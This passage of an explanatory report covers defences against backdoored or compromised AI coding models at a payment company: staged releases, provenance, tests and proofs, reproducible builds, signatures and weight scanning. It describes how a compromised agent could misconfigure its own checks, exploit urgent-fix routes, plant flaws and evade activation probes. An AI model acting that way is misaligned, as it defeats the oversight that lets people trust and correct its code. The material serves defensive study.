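Somebody discovered the problem in all of these cases, so they make delays look more effective than they are. A delay also works only if other people install the new version sooner. CrowdStrike's fault was discovered because computers crashed, and if every customer had waited a week, the computers would have crashed a week later. Security researchers who inspect new versions without relying on them reduce this problem.

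A backdoor may go unnoticed during the delay, because its trigger may not appear. Pinning the version doesn't help if the model was already compromised. With a closed model, the company can usually request a version by name, but it must trust the provider to keep the same weights behind that name. The model can also change from one request to the next, as when Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so the company should record which model answered each request.

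### Releasing to a few shops first

A *staged release* gives new code to a small group of users first and to everyone else later. If CrowdStrike had sent its update to 1% of its customers' machines and waited an hour, it might have crashed about 80,000 machines instead of more than eight million. NIST recommends staged releases with waiting periods but doesn't suggest how long the periods should be. NIST added this advice in the 2025 draft, which it revised under an executive order to cover the reliable delivery of software.

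The first stage will catch only faults that show up quickly. Suppose the payment service handles 10,000 refunds a day and sends 1% of them through the new code. A fault that spoils one refund in 100 has a 63% chance of appearing on the first day (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If it spoils one in 10,000, the chance is about 1%. The missing ownership check would probably go unnoticed at this stage, because the attacker can wait to exploit it until everyone has the new code.

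The company also needs a tested way to restore the old version. Suppose a shop has refunded €30 of an €80 order when the company withdraws the new feature. The old version doesn't support partial refunds, so it may treat the order as unrefunded and pay out the full €80, for a total of €110. The company can find this mistake in advance by making partial refunds on a test copy, restoring the old version and trying to refund the same orders again.

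NIST adds that software should prevent anyone from restoring a vulnerable version without authorisation. Otherwise, an attacker could bring back the faulty balance check after the company repaired it. Restoring old code doesn't recover money that has already gone out. If the model planted a flaw a year ago, last month's version probably contains it too.

### Urgent security fixes

Waiting is harder to justify when the change closes a hole that attackers may soon find. A wait is worthwhile if

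p × s × B > c

where p is the chance that the change contains a planted flaw, s is the chance that the wait would expose it, B is the harm it would do and c is the cost of waiting.

Suppose one change in 10,000 contains a planted flaw that would cost the company €5 million, and waiting a week would expose 30% of such flaws. Waiting is then worth €150 per change, so the company should postpone a new version of the harness if the delay costs €70 in lost convenience. But if there is a 2% chance each day that someone exploits the flaw the balance-check patch fixes and takes €100,000, delaying that patch by a week costs about €13,200 on average. Waiting would make sense only if the company believed that at least one such patch in about 114 contained a planted flaw.

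The company can sometimes make the wait less harmful instead. It could hold all refunds until the evening and compare the total refunded on each order with what the customer paid. Shops would get their refunds later, but a double refund would no longer go out unnoticed, and the developers would have time to read the patch.

A single waiting period would therefore be a mistake. The next table shows one possible set of rules for the payment company, using invented times.

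| Change | Minimum wait | Who can shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | 30 days, including a trial on past work | Two senior staff, if the provider withdraws the old version |
| New version of the harness or an extension | 7 days | Security staff, if it repairs a flaw in the tool |
| Ordinary feature | 1 day at 1% of shops, then 2 days at 10% | The team that owns the code |
| Urgent security fix | 1 hour at 1% of shops, then 4 hours at 10% | Two people on call |
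| New permissions or looser approval rules | 2 days | Nobody |

Removing a permission needs no wait, since the company may have to do it during an attack.

The fast route for urgent fixes is an obvious target. An attacker who controlled the repair agent would want to label every change urgent, so a person should decide which changes are urgent, based on proof that the flaw is real. An attacker who controlled the scanner could withhold a genuine flaw until they had a malicious change to send with the patch. To make this harder, the company could limit urgent patches to the code named in the report and have someone review them again within three days. NCSC-NZ's *Frontier AI* (2026), guidance from New Zealand's cyber agency, warns of increasing risk from vulnerabilities that AI helps to find, so the fast route will probably get busier. If half of all changes use it, the longer waits for other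 changes will offer little protection.

### Losing the main model

The company might lose its main model because the provider withdraws it or because the company no longer trusts it. A withdrawal doesn't make the existing code less trustworthy, so the company mainly needs another way to write and repair software. If the company stops trusting the model, it also has to cut the model off and reconsider the work the model has already done.

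The NCSC recommends an emergency shutdown to quickly stop any agent that behaves unexpectedly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. At the payment company, that would mean cancelling the agents' credentials, stopping their jobs in progress and blocking any of their changes that are waiting to merge. The company should keep the logs for investigators. It should also decide in advance what evidence would justify a shutdown and who can order one. One missing ownership check would not be enough evidence, because uncompromised models make that mistake too.

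A model from a second supplier is the quickest replacement if the company already uses it. An untested contract may turn out not to cover the company's tools or programming languages, so the second model should do a small share of the work all year. But if the second model is also the company's usual reviewer, it would have to both write and review the code if the first model is taken out of use, which would make it a single point of trust again. The company would then need a third model, or it would have to slow down enough for people to review everything.

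An open-weight model on the company's own computers is a useful third option. No supplier can switch it off, and the company can keep the exact file it tested. It will probably be weaker than the main model and may have a backdoor of its own, but it might be good enough for small repairs while new features wait. Some developers also need to know the refund code well enough to fix it without any model. The company could test this by having them repair an old flaw with the agents switched off.

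### Re-examining the model's old code

If a company stops trusting a model, it will need to know which code the model wrote, so it should record the model and version, the harness, the original request, the reviewers and the person who approved it for every change. NIST recommends collecting provenance data for all components of a release and suggests storing it separately from the release files. That advice is mainly about software components, but NIST's definition of provenance also covers the people and processes that changed them, which could reasonably include a model.

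The system should create these records automatically from the agent's identity. If agents use developers' accounts, the records will show only the developers' names. The company also has to keep the original record for each line, because a developer who changes only the line's spacing is then listed as its last editor.

It also needs to know what the model reviewed. If the model did the scanning, it may have missed flaws in code that people wrote years earlier, so the records must include the scans that found nothing.

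If a company records which model wrote each change, it can limit its review to code from the model it no longer trusts. Suppose that model wrote 400,000 lines and a careful reviewer can read 200 lines an hour. Reading everything would take one person 2,000 hours, or more than a year. If 5% of the lines affect money, logins or ownership, five people could read those in 20 hours each. They should then check the functions that those lines call, since an attacker might have put the flaw there. Without the records, if a second model had written the same amount of code, the company would have twice as much to read.

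Using fixed versions of the model also helps the company decide which code to review first. If the provider finds that someone altered the model on 1 June, the company can start with code written by versions released after that date. If nobody knows when the tampering happened, all the model's work is suspect. The reviewers should read the code without the old model's explanations. They should also write new tests from the original requests, because the old tests may contain the same omission as the code.

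## Checks that do not depend on a model's judgment

A second model can also overlook the missing ownership check, and separating permissions doesn't show whether the refund code is sound. Some older tools use fixed rules to check narrower properties of code, so a compromised model can't change their results by claiming that the code is safe. But these tools check only what somebody has specified, and none of the five in the table can infer that a shop should refund only its own orders.

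| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Does it find the missing ownership check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Source code and a set of rules | Places where the code breaks a rule | Only with a rule about who may load an order |
| Fuzzing | A running program and a definition of failure | Inputs that make it fail | Only if refunding another shop's order counts as a failure |
| Tests from a separate specification | A running program and the expected results | Passes and failures | Yes, if the specification covers ownership |
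| Formal proof | Code, a property and a proof | Acceptance or rejection of the proof | Only if the property covers ownership |
| Reproducible build | Source code and build instructions | A second copy of the finished program | No, because the flaw is in the source code |

### Static analysis and fuzzing

*Static analysis* examines code without running it by searching for known dangerous patterns or tracing where outside data goes. It works well on flaws that look much the same everywhere, such as a database query built from text a user typed. A missing check has no such pattern, which helps explain why Semgrep flagged only 2 of the 1,840 apps in Hirundo's test.

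The payment company could write its own rule requiring any function that loads an order to also call the function that compares the order's owner with the logged-in shop. The analyser would then find the missing call within minutes, in old code as well as new. But a compromised model could write code that makes the call and ignores the result, and that code would pass.

Livshits would rather prevent models from producing insecure code by putting hard limits on what they can generate, because softer steering leaves gaps. He cites one such technique that raised the share of secure programs from a small model from 59% to 92%, and a later paper that found it can make the code work less well. His own proposal is mostly an argument so far, but the company could get a similar effect with ordinary programming. It could require code to load orders through a single function that returns only the logged-in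 shop's orders, and use static analysis to reject code that loads them any other way. People would then need to read one function carefully instead of hundreds.

Fuzzing usually looks for inputs that crash the program. A refund to the wrong shop doesn't crash anything, so someone has to define it as a failure. The fuzzer also has to reach the flaw. Suppose order numbers are 12 random digits and the test database holds 1,000 orders from other shops. A million random guesses would have about a 0.1% chance of hitting one. If a developer gives the fuzzer a list of real order numbers, it will find the flaw almost at once, unless an attacker has made the flaw work only for one account.

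### Tests and proofs

To test the rule "a shop may refund only its own orders", one shop can try to refund another's order, which the system should refuse. The company could cover access rules systematically. Four kinds of user, 30 actions and two cases for each (the user's own data and somebody else's) make 240 combinations, and a person can mark each one as allowed or forbidden. An ordinary program can then turn the list into tests without a model's help. These tests would still miss the faulty balance check, because the list doesn't cover two requests arriving at the same moment.

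A *formal proof* can show that code has a stated property for every possible input. Someone writes the property in mathematical language, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step of the proof. It is safe to let a compromised model write the proof, because the checker rejects any invalid step. People still need to trust the checker, which can be short enough for experts to read in full, and to be sure that the property is the right one.

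1. If a shop owns an order, the service accepts its valid refund requests.
2. If the service accepts a refund request, the shop owns the order.

Code with no ownership check has the first property, because it accepts requests from everyone. The checker would be right to accept a proof of that property, but only the second property rules out the flaw. The two sentences use nearly the same words, so a busy developer could easily approve the wrong one. Even a proof of the second can mislead if the code takes the shop's identity from the request instead of the login, because the proof would then be about whatever identity the attacker typed in.

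Livshits describes two recent systems meant to make this kind of checking practical. Astrogator turns a request into a formal query, asks the user to confirm it, and compares the query with what the code does. On 1,260 programs for 21 tasks, it verified 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. If those rates held at the payment company, about 160 of 950 sound changes would fail verification and need human review. The rates may well not hold there, because Astrogator tracks system changes such as creating files and installing packages, which are simpler than refunds. They also measure only how well Astrogator compares code with a query, which it could do just as well if the query left out ownership.

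The other system, ARC, translates written policies into logic and checks statements against them. Its reported soundness is above 99%, meaning it almost never accepts a statement that doesn't follow from the policy. ARC can make several translations and compare them to catch errors, though translations by one model could share a misreading. Livshits is more worried about the developers, who must still settle unclear cases in both systems and tend to accept whatever AI proposes when they work quickly with it.

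### Reproducible builds

A build is *reproducible* if the same source code and build environment always produce the same file, bit for bit. Two teams with separate computers can then build the program and compare the results. If the files differ, someone may have tampered with one of the build systems after the reviewers approved the code. The comparison can't detect a flaw in the source code itself, such as a missing ownership check, because both files will have the same flaw.

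The teams also have to start from the code that people reviewed. If two teams had built XZ Utils from the backdoored release package instead of the public source code, their files would have matched despite the backdoor. The same would happen if both teams used a compiler with a Thompson-style backdoor. Some programmers are addressing the compiler problem by building compilers in stages from a tiny program that people can inspect. Guix, a system for building and installing software, can start from a 357-byte program.

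Comparing two builds requires no judgment, which makes it a better check than having a model inspect the finished program. In an early-2026 test described in HackerNoon's *Claude Can Code. Can It Detect Backdoors in Binaries?*, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found fairly obvious backdoors in small and medium-sized programs 49% of the time, and most of the models often flagged clean programs. Newer models may do better.

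### When a model sets up the checks

These tools lose much of their independence if the coding agent also configures them. The agent could tell the static analyser to skip the folder with the refund code, set up the fuzzer to log in as only one shop, or write the first of the two properties instead of the second. Each tool would then run correctly and report no problems. None of this would look very suspicious, because honest developers also add exceptions to silence false alarms.

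The company can test whether its tools detect missing ownership checks without knowing who wrote the tools. In a copy of the service, a program can delete each ownership check in turn and rerun the tools. If the service has 40 such checks and the tools report 31 of the deletions, the other nine checks could disappear unnoticed. This test can't reveal that the model left out a check, because there is nothing to delete. For that, the company needs the list of 240 combinations, and a person has to fill it in.

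### What a signature on a model shows

A model's weights are also a file, so the company can at least confirm that it has the right one. A publisher *signs* a model by applying a secret key to the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the publisher signed that exact file. A *build attestation* is a signed statement of how the file was made, including the code and data used in training.

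If the company checks the signature every time it loads the model, it will detect an edit like Papailiopoulos's, provided the attacker made it after the publisher signed the file. Attestations don't rule out tampering before release. Pal, Rai and Nag, three academics writing in Business Today, point out that a backdoored model can have a complete set of valid attestations. In their view, attestations move trust from the file to whoever signed the statement. An outsider can't check the statement by repeating the training, because the weights would normally differ even if the statement were true.

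Scovetta (2026) announced the Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance in October in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. According to Help Net Security, the two companies advise organisations to record the integrity of any unsigned model as an open risk. They also warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without hurting its performance. Each of these steps changes the file, so the publisher's signature no longer covers it and whoever made the new version would have to sign it.

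A company should check a model file's signature before opening it, because some models come in the Pickle format, which can run code as soon as someone loads the file. Business Today reported that in February 2024 researchers found about a hundred models that ran code when loaded on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models.

In December NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools that uses a list of risks it developed with Microsoft, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. The tools test models for weaknesses and help developers reduce them. Like any behavioural test, they can miss a backdoor if they don't include its trigger.

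### Looking for backdoors in the weights

A company that has the model's weights can also search them for a backdoor. Microsoft's scanner, described earlier, collects text the model has memorised and searches it for possible triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors always produced the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The payment company would be more concerned about models trained to write insecure code, and the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of the six tested. The largest model in the evaluation had 14 billion parameters.

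Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. The 95% confidence interval for the rate runs up to about 25%. Even a much lower rate could make most alarms false, because nearly all the models a company scans will be clean. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, only about one alarm in 12 will be real.

The scanner can find a trigger more easily when it is a fixed phrase, partly because partial or approximate versions of the phrase often activate the backdoor too, as The Hacker News explains. A trigger based on meaning is harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive writing about a fictional series. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and that text would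 not have activated it.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for triggers without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the weights of the original base model from those of the fine-tuned one, then calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are almost useless, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the task. The rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compared each token's score s with its scores in several clean fine-tuned models:

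z = (s − average of the clean scores) ÷ standard deviation of the clean scores

Khilar planted 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, and in all 14 the token with the highest z was part of the real trigger. Khilar then trained eight models, as an attacker might, to obey the trigger while keeping this score low. The method failed on all eight, and the backdoors worked as well as before. The method also can't find a backdoor that was already in the base model, because the subtraction removes it. The backdoors Khilar tested made a model agree with a user's wrong answers, so the results are weak evidence about insecure code.

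Larger models seem to be harder to check. Khilar cites a different detector whose score fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion (0.5 is no better than guessing). Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, after a multi-year programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Methods that only analyse weights worked best on small models. Methods that run the model and work backwards to the trigger were more successful but took much more computing. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection infeasible for today's largest language models. They also found that clean models can develop accidental triggers from misleading patterns in their training data, so finding a trigger does not prove that anyone planted it.

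There may also be a theoretical limit on detecting backdoors. Khilar summarises proofs that someone who constructs a network's weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient test. The proofs cover simpler networks and image models, not code models. Another paper argues that a backdoor taught through poisoned examples should be recoverable from the weights, because an investigator can reconstruct whatever a model can learn from examples. If both results applied to code models, an insider who edits the weights would be harder to catch than an outsider who poisons web pages.

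Some detectors instead monitor the model while it runs. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy and no false alarms, but only on one backdoored model, and it leaves insecure code to future work. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes probes of a model's internal activity that were very good at detecting when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, though an attacker who knew about a probe could train the model to evade it.

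A company that finds a backdoor may not be able to remove it. When Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, so a company that finds a backdoor should replace the model.

### How much people still read

People have to write the rules for these tools and notice the flaws that no rule covers, and they have less time for this than they used to. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

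| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per reviewer | Baseline | About 2 times baseline |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that a person commented on in review | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

The company now handles 310 pull requests in the time it used to handle 100. About 99 of those 310 go without human review, compared with 11 of the earlier 100. The typical reviewer still comments on about three pull requests a month and has dealt with most of the extra work by approving changes without comment.

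The company did not have to reverse a larger share of its changes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It probably is for bugs that people notice, but not for planted flaws that remain hidden, because nobody reverses a change over a flaw they haven't found. The evidence also comes from one company, which had given its developers unlimited access to AI tools, so other companies may have changed less.

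Open-source AI projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compared early 2024 with spring 2026 across projects from 224 organisations. Reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate on changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% on other changes. Regular contributors using AI typically submitted about three times as much code as before. Reviewers therefore seem to write about as many comments as before, but on far more code. This evidence is only suggestive, because fewer comments per line could also mean that the code has improved.

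Even when a person takes part, they may not be checking the code independently. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study by Duma and colleagues in which many AI-written pull requests got no review, and the people involved in the others were often steering the agent. More time alone won't solve the problem either. EviLLM's participants had no time limit and still missed flaws in short programs.

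### Which changes deserve a person's attention

The payment company should have people review changes to the rules before changes to the code. A new scanner exception, a revised property or an altered build instruction may take three minutes to understand, so a developer could check 20 of them in the hour it takes to read one long code rewrite. A mistake in any of the 20 could disable a check on everything the agents write afterwards.

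Once these checks are in place, people should concentrate on changes that no rule covers yet. Rereading code for ownership mistakes adds little if a proof already rules them out. When an agent adds partial refunds, for example, it is more useful to ask who should never be able to make one and whether any test would fail if they could.

Bodkin and colleagues suggest that independent auditors choose a piece of work and require the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, any release that depended on that work would be delayed. The proposal is meant for AI developers and is still untested, but the payment company could try something similar. Auditors would pick some of the work because it is risky and some at random.

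Random audits are good at exposing widespread problems but not isolated ones. If nobody understands a fifth of the company's changes, ten random audits have an 89% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If only one of 2,000 changes contains a planted flaw, ten audits have a 0.5% chance of including it.

### What each measure does against each route

In the final table, "stops" means that an attack by that route fails if the company applies the measure every time. "Limits" means that the measure makes the attack harder or less harmful, but the attack can still succeed.

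A signature from the original publisher exposes later changes to a model or an extension. It doesn't help if the model was compromised before the publisher signed it, if a gateway alters the model's answers, or if a compromised build system signs its own output. Scanning the weights helps only if the backdoor is in the weights.

Tests and proofs apply to code from any source, so they limit every route by which a compromise could spread, but they check only the rules that somebody has written. Tests can catch tampering that happens during the build only if they run on the finished program. Rebuilding the program stops such tampering if the second build uses separate machines and a separate compiler, but it reproduces any flaw already in the source code.

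Review by a person or a second model may catch a flaw planted in a pull request, but it doesn't cover what the build system does afterwards. If a compromised gateway also carries the second model's requests, the attacker can alter that model's verdict. When a compromised scanner omits a flaw in old code from its report, there is no pull request for a person to review, though a second model might report the flaw. Separate permissions limit what a hijacked agent can reach and keep agents out of the build system, but they can't make a scanner report what it finds.

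| Route | Signature | Weight scan | Tests and proofs | Rebuild | Human review | Second model | Separate permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model compromised before release | Does not help | Limits | Limits | Does not help | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Weights altered after release | Stops | Limits | Limits | Does not help | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Altered editor extension | Stops | Does not help | Limits | Does not help | Limits | Limits | Limits |
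| Compromised gateway | Does not help | Does not help | Limits | Does not help | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Instructions hidden in text the agent reads | Does not help | Does not help | Limits | Does not help | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Tampering during the build | Does not help | Does not help | Limits | Stops | Does not help | Does not help | Limits |
| Backdoored scanner hides a flaw | Does not help | Limits | Limits | Does not help | Does not help | Limits | Does not help |
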